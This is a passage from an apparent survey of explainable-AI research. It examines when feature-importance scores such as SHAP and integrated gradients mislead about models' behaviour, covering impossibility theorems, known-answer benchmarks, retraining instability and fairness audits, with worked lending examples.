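| | Output at £28,000 | £30,000 (applicant) | £32,000 | £40,000 (baseline) | Importance score of income |
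|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 50 | 52 | 60 | −10 |
| Model B | 52 | 50 | 48 | 60 | −10 |
| Model C | 48 | 50 | 52 | 44 | +6 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its output for the baseline. SHAP, integrated gradients and every other complete method therefore give the same scores.

Models A and B have the same importance score, but a pay rise of £2,000 raises the applicant's output to 52 in Model A and lowers it to 48 in Model B. Models A and C respond identically to any pay change of up to £2,000, but their importance scores have opposite signs. The importance score depends on the output at £40,000, which does not affect what a small pay rise does.

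Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that flexible models always allow such pairs, whatever the case, the feature and the two behaviours that a reader wants to tell apart. They treat the reader of an explanation as someone carrying out a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about the model near the case, for example that the output rises with income (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). The reader sees only the importance scores, written $\phi$, and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. Any rule for reading the scores, however clever, is a function $h$ of this kind. Two numbers measure its quality:

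- **Specificity** is the probability that the reader correctly keeps the null hypothesis, taken for the rising model where this probability is lowest.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the reader correctly rejects it, taken for the falling model where this probability is lowest.

A reader who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. For such a reader the two add up to 1 whatever the rejection rate, so a useful rule needs a higher total.

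The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP have both properties. (Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but it would need a different proof.) There are two assumptions:

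1. The feature can take any value in a range around the case, and the baseline puts some weight on values in that range that lie outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. One training case with a somewhat different income is enough.
2. The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour near the case, it includes models that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this assumption if they use the common ReLU units, which make a network's output piecewise linear. Linear regression does not.

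Under these assumptions, every rule for reading the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof constructs pairs like Models A and B. It starts with a function that rises near the case and extends it beyond the neighbourhood with a straight line. By completeness, the score is the output at the case minus the function's average over the baseline. Changing the line's slope changes this average, so some slope gives a score of exactly 0. The same construction works for a function that falls near the case. Both functions use only one feature, so by linearity the other features also score 0. The rising and falling models therefore have identical scores, and the reader rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h(0)$ for both. Specificity is then at most $1-h(0)$ and sensitivity is at most $h(0)$,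 so their sum is at most 1.

As a result, a positive score does not establish that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero does not establish that the model ignores the feature, although scores are commonly read both ways. A hospital could not use a zero score to rule out that an X-ray classifier relies on a watermark. The theorem does not cover yes/no features, because they have no neighbouring values, but both flags in Model 2 in the previous section still scored zero when the baseline was an applicant with neither.

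Even for a very simple curve, a score can have the opposite sign to the slope. Take $f(x)=x^2-x$ at $x=1$, with baseline values of +0.8 and −0.8 equally likely. The output at $x=1$ is 0, and the slope there is $2x-1=+1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output. The outputs at the two baseline values are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64, so the attribution is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. Someone who saw the minus sign and lowered $x$ to raise the output would instead lower it, to as little as −0.25 at $x=0.5$. The score is still correct as a comparison with the baseline. It is negative because the output is high at −0.8, on the far side of the curve's lowest point.

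Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score has the wrong sign in the family $ax^n-x$ when $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, the probability is between 25% and 50% if $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1 over the baseline. For $n=2$ and the baseline above, the score is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which has a probability of 31%. This family is far too small to satisfy the second assumption, so the problem does not depend on a rich class of models.

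Plain gradients do better on questions about very small changes in a feature. For the curve above, the gradient is +1, which is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient-based test has a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for detecting whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. Complete and linear methods still cannot beat guessing on that question. However, how small the change must be depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient. In Model B, the gradient at £30,000 is −1 per £1,000, which correctly describes the effect of a £2,000 pay rise, but a £10,000 pay rise would add 10 points.

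The score of −10 does give the effect of that larger rise, since moving from £30,000 to the baseline income of £40,000 adds exactly 10 points in both Model A and Model B. With several features, the scores together give the effect of moving all of them to the baseline, but not the effect of moving only one. The theorem does not undermine the scores of linear models, because its second assumption excludes them. If a lender guaranteed that its score never falls as income rises, the applicant could rule out Model B, but the guarantee alone would then establish the direction of the change, and the −10 would add no information about it.

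For other questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model. Someone with access to it can enter £32,000 and read off the answer. Testing whether a feature matters anywhere in a range takes more runs, but their theorem on such tests shows that the number is manageable if the output cannot change too fast. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 unit per unit of the feature, and the question is whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever moves the output by 0.01. If it does, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least 0.01 long, a fifth of the range. A random trial lands in that stretch at least one time in five, so 11 trials find it with a probability above 90%, and they never give a false positive. Testing thirty features one at a time would take 330 runs, fewer than the 500 or so that SHAP uses by default. The number of runs rises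 steeply if features have to vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features at once.

### Narrowing down the model

Other explanation methods are neither complete nor linear, and a reader might learn something useful from a score without learning how the output responds to a change. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, therefore set a lower bar and applied it to four kinds of explanation. In the version of 30 November 2026, they call an explanation informative if it rules out anything at all about how the model treats other cases. Their definition has four steps:

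1. Start with the class $\mathcal F$ of all models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. When the reader learns the prediction for a case $x_0$, keep the models that make this prediction. Call this set $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$.
3. When the reader sees the explanation, keep only those models that would also receive this explanation. Call this smaller set $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$.
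4. Draw a random sample $S$ of other cases. For each of the two sets, list all the combinations of predictions that its models could make on the sample.

The explanation is informative if the second list has a chance of being shorter than the first:

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big)>0$$

The lender's formula passes easily if the reader knows it is linear, because the importance scores −4 and −10 are then enough to reconstruct it.

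An explanation can rule out a few models and still not pass. A decision tree's output is flat between its splits, so its gradient is zero for practically every applicant. A gradient of zero at an income of £30,000 rules out trees that split at exactly £30,000, but some tree that splits at £29,999.99 makes the same predictions for everyone in the sample, so the explanation rules out no predictions.

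Günther and colleagues proved the following results for continuous features. In the table, an anchor is a rule, such as "income below £32,000 and less than five years at address", together with the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
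| Interventional SHAP | a tree of any depth; a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth; any continuous function | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| The closest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth; any continuous function |

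The proof for gradients starts with any function that makes the right prediction for the case, and bends it within a region around the case too small to contain anyone from the sample. The bend can produce whatever gradient the explanation reported without changing the predictions for the sample. This works even if the function is a straight line with tiny wiggles, so gradients are uninformative for such functions too.

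SHAP needs a different argument because its scores depend on outputs far from the case. Interventional SHAP mixes the applicant's values with other people's, so it uses only the model's overall average output and its outputs at points that share at least one value with the applicant, such as an income of exactly £30,000. If features vary continuously, nobody in a random sample shares an exact value with the applicant. A sufficiently deep tree can therefore put each person in the sample in a tiny leaf of their own, give them any outputs, and still reproduce the applicant's SHAP scores. A tree of depth 3 can't do this once the sample and the applicant occupy all of its leaves, because it has at most eight and none are left to adjust.

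The result for sums of one-feature trees is more surprising, because these models have no interactions and SHAP describes them as well as it can describe any model. A feature's score is exactly the value of its own function for this applicant minus that function's average. But if the function can jump anywhere, we cannot infer its value at £31,000 from its value at £30,000. The lack of interactions makes an additive summary accurate, as the previous section showed, but it is not enough to make one applicant's explanation informative about other applicants.

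Collecting more explanations does not help by this standard. For the rich classes in the table, the negative results hold for any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations, counterfactuals or non-overlapping anchors. Models A and B illustrate why. Their scores at £30,000 and £32,000 would distinguish them, since the score rises by 2 in one and falls by 2 in the other, but the two predictions already show the same difference. Günther and colleagues count a model as excluded only if it is certain to be wrong. They leave to future research whether a reader with a thousand explanations could learn more by accepting a probable conclusion.

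The assumption of continuous features also matters. Credit files often record whole years and banded incomes, so applicants share exact values. Günther and colleagues prove for a similar case that SHAP is informative if the model is constant within each cell of a fixed grid and the data reach every cell. It can become uninformative again if features are so strongly correlated that most cells are empty.

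Despite these theorems, explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data, where a misleading hint does little harm. The theorems also suggest that a lender could publish guarantees alongside an explanation. Suppose the gradient for income is 0.4 points per £1,000. This figure alone does not guarantee anything about the effect of a £2,000 pay rise. If the lender also guarantees that the slope changes by no more than 0.05 for each £1,000, the rise must add between 0.7 and 0.9 points. Similarly, a counterfactual is more informative with a guarantee that no smaller change would reverse the decision, because every closer point must then have the same outcome as the applicant. The search programs used to find counterfactuals in practice do not give this guarantee.

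An informative explanation may still be of little use. The definition does not specify what a reader could learn or how, and Günther and colleagues call it a necessary but not sufficient condition.

### Ranking the features that decided the case

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang found a problem that affects even tiny models. Their example in *Explainability is Not a Game* is a decision tree that a college uses to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up.

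| Predicted activities | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student, urban or not | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other student, not urban | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Other student, urban | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The college wants to explain the prediction of 1 for an urban honours science student. Every honours student gets a 1 and nobody else does, so honours status alone determines whether the prediction is 1. But if all twelve combinations of feature values are equally likely, SHAP gives honours status a score of 0, urban background +0.08 and sciences −0.5.

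The score is zero because the changes honours status makes to the expected prediction cancel exactly over all the orders in which the features can become known. If honours status becomes known first, the expected prediction falls from the average of 1.42 to 1. If the field of study is already known, the expected prediction is 0.5, and honours status raises it to 1.

Changing the predictions for other people can reorder the list. If the two arts predictions, neither of which is for an honours student, drop from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status moves from last place to first. Its score becomes 0.28, compared with −0.22 for sciences and 0.03 for urban background.

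Marques-Silva and Huang use a definition of relevance from formal logic. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and keep only the sets from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise. For this student, the only such set contains only honours status.

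To see how common such conflicts are, they examined every function that takes four yes/no features and gives a yes/no answer, apart from the two that always give the same answer. More than 99% of these 65,534 functions had at least one kind of conflict between SHAP scores and relevance. Some kinds were rare, and none of the functions showed the complete reversal in the student example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends part of this result to larger models by showing that, for any number of features from four upwards, there are yes/no functions in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

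Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, reduced the example to two yes/no features. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, the output is −0.5 if $x_2=0$ and 1.5 if $x_2=1$. At (1, 1), SHAP gives 0 to $x_1$, which determines the output, and 0.25 to $x_2$, which has no influence there. The score for $x_1$ is zero because its half of the −0.5 interaction between the two features cancels its main effect of +0.25.

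This tree is only two levels deep, so limiting depth does not guarantee that SHAP's ranking matches relevance, even though it makes SHAP informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) gives conflicts of the same kind for functions with a limit on how fast they can change, so smoothness does not guarantee a match either.

Defenders of SHAP can reply that its scores correctly explain how a prediction differs from the average. Here the prediction of 1 is 0.42 below average, and the scores divide this gap among the features. Science students have a lower average prediction than arts students, so learning that the student studies sciences should lower one's expectation. On this view, the theorem shows that "importance" has two meanings and that SHAP measures only one of them. The other concerns what determined the decision,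 and a SHAP score of zero does not show that a feature played no part in that.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the value function $v$, the expected output when only some features are known. The critics do not reject the Shapley formula itself, and Létoffé and colleagues propose two replacements for $v$. The simpler one records only whether the output stays the same as the applicant's, then runs SHAP as usual. They tried it on 112 cases across six small trees from earlier work on the problem. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version did so in none. But the trees were already known for this fault, and the modification carries no general guarantee.

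Their other replacement does carry one:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the values of the features in }S\text{ guarantee the decision}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the student example, $v$ jumps from 0 to 1 when honours status becomes known, whatever order the features are revealed in. Honours status therefore scores 1 and the other features score 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved that under this definition a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

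The new scores lose some of the information in the old ones. In the lender's model, neither income nor time at address guarantees the refusal by itself, because a change in the other can reverse it. Both are needed, so each scores 0.5. These scores have no sign or units, whereas the original −4 and −10 showed how much each feature lowered the score. The guarantee must also hold for every possible combination of values, including combinations that never occur in real people.

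Checking such guarantees can be very slow. For one family of logical circuits, ordinary SHAP scores can be computed efficiently, but the new scores are NP-hard to compute, so no efficient method is known or expected. The program nuSHAP avoids this problem by sampling orders of features and checking the guarantee only against a collection of recorded cases. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three features. The paper reports "essentially no correlation", but its figures are more mixed. The average overlap was zero for handwritten digits and at most 0.2 for several tables of data, but 0.84 for the iris flower data, which has only four features.

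### How much worst cases matter for trained models

Constructed examples may prove little about ordinary models, since nobody trains a model to defeat its explanation. This objection has some force against the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, because specificity and sensitivity depend on the worst model in each group. One bad pair of models is enough to bring their sum down to 1, so the inequality would hold even if a rule for reading SHAP scores were right about nearly every model ever trained.

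Bilodeau and colleagues answer that statisticians hold ordinary tests to the same worst-case standard, and that their construction yields infinitely many bad pairs. Neither point shows how often training produces such a model. Their calculation for $ax^n-x$ gives a frequency, but for models drawn from a normal distribution, not trained ones. The count over functions with four features has the same limitation. Their experiments on trained networks are better evidence, since SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem, with a computer-checked proof, that also starts from models training does produce, which are equally accurate but rank strongly correlated features in opposite orders.

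Günther and colleagues' distinction between limited and unlimited depth is hard to apply to trained models, which always have a finite depth. An analyst can rewrite a boosted model of 100 trees, each six levels deep, as a single tree with at most 600 levels. SHAP is then informative by the theorem for limited depth. But the proof relies on a sample that fills all the leaves, and a tree of that depth can have $2^{600}$ of them. No realistic dataset could fill that many, so in practice the positive result is no more helpful than the negative one.

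A reader's existing knowledge of the model therefore matters more than whether its depth is finite. Developers know how deep their trees are, which constraints they imposed and how the model behaves on thousands of test cases, and they can run it again whenever a score looks odd. For them, a score is one piece of evidence among many, and it can be useful if it is usually right. A refused applicant typically has one prediction and one list, so the unlimited classes in the theorems fairly describe what the model might be from the applicant's position. Worst-case reasoning is also appropriate when the lender has an interest in the answer, because the lender chooses the model, the explanation method and the baseline.

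## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Importance scores are hard to check on an ordinary model because there is no independent record of how much each input mattered. Some researchers get around this by asking questions they can answer by rerunning the model, such as what happens to the output if income rises. Others generate data from a formula they chose and compare the scores with it.

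### Predicting how a trained network responds

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the bad pairs of models in their theorem. They used five tables of data (on wines, credit approvals, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds to similar accuracy and explained each network's predictions for 20 test cases.

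To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. These settled two questions:

- **Direction:** is the output higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- **Sensitivity:** does the output vary more than it does in 80% of similar trials on other cases?

They then answered the same questions from the importance scores alone. They answered "up" to the direction question if the score exceeded a cut-off, and "yes" to the sensitivity question if the score's absolute value exceeded a cut-off. They tried 40 cut-offs and compared the hits and false alarms with those of random guessing.

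On the tables, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally did better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that used the average, but both versions were often close to guessing. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly perturbed copies of a case, did much better than guessing on some tables and no better on others. On the images, all five methods performed about as well as guessing in both tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often simple enough for a local slope to describe them well.

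The direction test puts SHAP at a disadvantage. In the lender's formula, more income always raises the score, yet the refused applicant's income has an importance score of −4 because it is below average. An above-average income would have a positive score. A cut-off therefore separates high earners from low earners and cannot be used to tell the direction of the effect, even though the model is linear. Gradients and LIME's coefficients are slopes, so they do not have this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues chose the rule because people read scores this way in published applications, and the test does show that the practice is unsafe. But a reader who also knew the baseline could do better on a nearly linear model. SHAP's poor results on sensitivity are harder to excuse, since that test ignores the sign.

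The image results also support only a narrow conclusion, because the true answers concerned a small change to a single pixel, while the version of SHAP used for images hides whole groups of pixels at a time. A heat map could fail this test and still mark the right part of a picture.

### Synthetic data with a computed answer

Early tests of explanations mostly used image models. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced sanity checks, in which they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, or trained it on shuffled labels, and looked at whether its heat maps changed. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same map for a network with random weights, so the map could not be showing what the network had learned. A method can pass this check and still mark the wrong pixels. In 2019, Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim devised a stricter test by pasting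 objects into scenes, so that they knew in advance which part of the image should matter more to a given network.

Benchmarks with a known answer remained less common for tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) introduced one with three tasks. Each task has 5,000 cases with 20 features, and a formula using only five or six of those features assigns each case to one of three classes. The formula is a weighted sum in the linear task, includes squares, sines and one product in the curved task, and consists mostly of products in the interaction task. Katakam trained a neural network on each task, then applied five explanation methods to its correct predictions.

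The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the true scores (1 is a perfect match), followed by the share of total attribution that went to irrelevant features.

| Method | Linear | Curved | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 / 17% | 0.36 / 62% | 0.23 / 63% |
| SHAP | 0.64 / 16% | 0.51 / 41% | 0.47 / 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 25% | 0.40 / 45% | 0.43 / 53% |
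| Gradient × input | 0.52 / 30% | 0.40 / 46% | 0.43 / 54% |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 / 7% | 0.52 / 24% | 0.53 / 40% |

Among the four established methods, LIME had the best rank correlation on the linear task, as expected of a method that fits straight lines, and the worst on the curved and interaction tasks. On those two tasks, it gave 62% and 63% of its attribution to irrelevant features, not much less than the 70% to 75% they would get if attribution were spread evenly over all 20 features. SHAP was the best of the four on the same two tasks, but about half of its attribution on the interaction task went to features with no influence on the true class.

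AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies each feature's distance from the average by a gradient, after filtering out directions in which the network's output rarely varies across the training data. It had the best figures in the table but was not the best on every measure. LIME picked out more of the five most important features on the linear task (92% against 90%), and SHAP tied with AGOP-IxG on the curved task.

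These figures depend on what counts as the right answer. For the curved and interaction tasks, Katakam defines a feature's true importance as its value multiplied by the slope of the true formula. The curved task, for example, includes the term $x_1^2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and its square averages 1. At $x_1=1$ the slope is 2, so the contribution under this definition is $1 \times 2 = 2$. The Shapley value is $1^2-1=0$, because the term is exactly at its average. A perfectly computed SHAP score would therefore count as an error. The definition is closest to the methods that multiply gradients by inputs, but the plain version of that approach did poorly, so the definition alone cannot explain the new method's lead.

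The attribution to irrelevant features is easier to interpret, since a feature missing from the formula should score zero under either definition. But on the curved and interaction tasks, Katakam's networks fitted the training labels perfectly, including their random errors, and may have used irrelevant features to do so. A method that gives such a feature a nonzero score may be describing the network correctly even though the formula omits it, as SHAP did in the noise simulation by Molnar and colleagues.

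On real data, where there is no formula, Katakam used a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). It replaces the highest-ranked features with their averages, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy is lost. If the ranking is good, accuracy should drop fast. On census data and credit card defaults, the five methods differed by less than 3%. Integrated gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last on the census data, while LIME came first on the defaults. With four of the methods, accuracy on the census data rose from 81.5% to about 82% after the top 5% to 10% of features were replaced, probably because other features carried the same information. When features are this redundant, the test hardly distinguishes a good ranking from a mediocre one.

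### Recovering true effects in business data

Some researchers use importance scores to learn about customers or markets rather than about the model itself. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, the researchers treated the explanations as evidence about the world, such as what makes customers leave. The share was 16.1% in leading journals.

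To test this practice, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the number of curved and interaction terms, with three levels of each. For every dataset they trained several types of model, kept the best one and compared its explanations with the formula behind the data:

- For **direction**, they changed one feature and checked whether its SHAP score moved the same way as the true outcome. For LIME they used the sign of the coefficient.
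- For **strength**, they ranked the features by average importance and calculated the rank correlation with the true ranking.

Both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but each did poorly on some datasets. In the worst datasets, SHAP's rank correlation for strength fell to about 0.5, and LIME got the direction right only about half the time, no better than chance.

SHAP's good average on direction does not contradict the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the two tests use different information. Wang and colleagues compare two SHAP scores for the same feature. In the lender's formula, income scores −4 at £30,000 and −3.2 at £32,000, and the increase correctly shows that income helps. A refused applicant has only the −4 and so cannot make this comparison. The formulas Wang and colleagues tested were also fairly simple, with nothing more complicated than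 squares and products of two features.

More accurate models had better explanations. When accuracy rose by 5 percentage points, SHAP's share of correct directions rose by about 10 points on average. But even accurate models had some wrong explanations, and neither careful tuning of the explanation methods nor averaging over ten good models eliminated them. Of the data's properties, correlation between features harmed the explanations most. Correlated features can stand in for each other, so a model can predict well while relying on the wrong one. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores can suggest hypotheses about the data but cannot confirm them.

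### Different scores for the same case

Methods often disagree about a case, as in the comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, but this does not mean that one of them has failed. For the term $x_1^2$, SHAP gives 0 and multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2, and each value is correct by its own method's definition.

Agreement between methods is not good evidence either. Katakam argues that judging methods by whether they agree is circular, since this rewards them for resembling each other. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both had a rank correlation of about 0.43 with the truth on the interaction task. Because they share most of their mathematics, if they gave an applicant the same top reason, the second explanation would add little support to the first.

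The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Bilodeau and colleagues got different results from integrated gradients by changing only the baseline, and they see no way to tell which baseline suits a task without already knowing a good deal about the model.

### Averaging scores into one ranking

SHAP software usually includes a chart that ranks features by their average absolute score over all cases. For *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used such rankings somewhere in their work.

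A feature's average score does not show how its influence varies between people. Suppose one feature scores 3 for a fifth of applicants and 0 for the rest, while another scores 0.5 for everybody. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, so the first feature ranks higher, although the second has more influence for four applicants in five.

Okeson and colleagues found this pattern in a model that uses US census data to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average score but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower average score (0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gains) but were in the top three for 34% of people. Capital losses ranked eighth by average score but second by the gap between their highest and lowest scores, because a few people had very large losses.

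They suggest showing several rankings side by side: by average, by full range, by range excluding the top and bottom 5%, and by how often a feature reaches the top three. Seven of the developers tried this. Most had first described the model by naming a few top features, and the extra rankings made them less sure of those descriptions. One developer traced the high rank of capital gains to outliers. Several worried that they would not have time for such comparisons at work. The study was small and everyone saw the single ranking first, so it shows how developers might use the rankings but not whether their conclusions became more accurate.

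### Retraining with correlated features

A feature ranking can describe one model perfectly and still change when the developer retrains the model. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models, whose accuracies differed by at most 3 percentage points. In one dataset, the same feature ranked anywhere from 1st to 11th out of 20, depending on the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, by Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, proves that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose income and debt ratio are strongly correlated, and training can produce two equally good models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on debt ratio. Any fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other will be wrong for one of the models. So no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features.

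That is nearly the whole proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. It assumes only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they will exist whenever the two features are interchangeable in the data and training involves some randomness, because swapping the features in a good model gives another good model.

Correlation alone does not make the importance ranking of two features unstable. In 50 boosted-tree models of breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and are about equally important. Their order reversed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, reversed only 2% of the time. On data from the online lender Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none had an unstable order.

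In the breast cancer data, 175 of 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance, so changing the explanation method did not help. Part of the instability arose because the experiment gave each model its own test cases. When every model had the same test cases, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted-tree models on each and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. They found 52 unstable datasets, or 68%. The paper's introduction presents this figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but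 the survey did not measure that, since the unstable pair could be near the bottom of the ranking.

Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative estimate, since 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the count can also be too high. If only 5% of models rank a pair in the opposite order from the rest, three or more in a sample of 20 will still do so about 8% of the time. A dataset with twenty independent pairs of this kind would count as unstable about four times in five. This may be one reason the share of unstable datasets rose from 35% among those with fewer than 20 features to 93% among those with more.

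A simulation of lending comes closer to what an applicant would experience. Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 loan applications and trained 25 models. Each application had eight features, five of which were correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model was used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might not mind, since both mean their income was too low.

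The paper also predicts how lopsided the scores become, and these numbers are less secure than the theorem. In gradient boosting, whichever correlated feature the first tree uses takes credit for the information they share, and later trees find little left for the others. If the features have a correlation of $\rho$, the predicted ratio between the favoured feature's score and another's is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

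The formula assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and that the favoured feature captures all of the shared information. Lean confirms that the formula follows from these assumptions, but not that they fit real models. Caraker and colleagues measured the ratio of splits in trained models:

| Correlation | Predicted ratio | Trees of depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
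|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The prediction is reasonable at a correlation of 0.5 but too high by a factor of about five or more at 0.95. A single split captures only part of a feature's information, and correcting for this improves the fit for trees of depth 1. Importance is also only roughly proportional to the number of splits. Importance per split typically varies between features by 35% for trees of depth 1 and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the ratios as order-of-magnitude predictions.

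Their remedy is to train many models, average the SHAP scores and report a tie where two features remain indistinguishable. In simulated data, averaging 25 models cut reversals to below 1%. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the order still reversed 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. They report no reversals for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so they could compute only one such average.

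A less demanding way to use several models is to treat their disagreement as a warning that an explanation may be wrong. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, SHAP recovered the true ranking of features better in datasets where equally accurate models agreed on the ranking. The correlation between this agreement and SHAP's accuracy was 0.79 for the ranking, but only 0.33 for the direction of effects.

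Averaging explanations across models suits a scientist who wants to know which features carry information about an outcome, or a developer choosing which data to collect. It does not suit someone refused a loan, because the lender used one particular model to decide. If that model relied on salary and 24 others would have relied on bonus, the average would give the applicant the wrong reason.

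## Checking a model for discrimination

An auditor checking a lending model for discrimination by race or sex might start with the importance scores of those features. Lenders usually keep both out of their models, and interventional SHAP correctly gives a score of exactly zero, for every applicant, to any feature a model does not use. A score of zero does not show how differently the model treats the groups.

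### A score of zero and a large gap

Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.9 for applicants with a certain flag on their credit file and 0.1 for everyone else. Equal numbers of applicants come from two groups, X and Y. The model never sees the group, but 80% of Group X have the flag, compared with 20% of Group Y. The average predicted risks are:

- Group X: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Group Y: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

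The flag is a proxy, meaning a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. If the lender approves everyone with a risk below 0.5, it approves 20% of Group X and 80% of Group Y. An auditor who added group membership to the list of features would find that it scores 0, while the flag scores +0.4 for people who have it and −0.4 for people who don't.

Conditional SHAP does react to the proxy. For a member of Group X, learning the group before the flag raises the expected risk from 0.5 to 0.74, and learning it after the flag changes nothing. Averaging these two effects gives group membership a score of +0.12 for everyone in Group X. For everyone in Group Y, the score is −0.12. These scores show that group membership is correlated with something the model uses, but they would be the same whether the flag predicted default well or not at all. They also account for only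 half of the gap between the groups, and the other half appears in the flag's own score.

Group membership can score zero even when the model uses it directly, just as honours status scored zero in the college example although it determined the prediction.

Some researchers have nevertheless treated a low score for a sensitive feature as a guarantee of equal approval rates. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) found this claim in some of the 175 papers they reviewed for *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They reply that rates can differ despite a low score, because other features can carry the same information, as the flag does. They add that equal rates don't require a low score, since groups may differ in their other features and a model may have to use the group to even out the results.

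A model can also be fairer if it uses group membership. Deck and colleagues give the example of a standardised test used to predict success at college. Some applicants can afford coaching and a second attempt, so the same test result may mean different things in different groups. A model can allow for this if its inputs include the applicant's group; otherwise it applies the majority's pattern to everyone.

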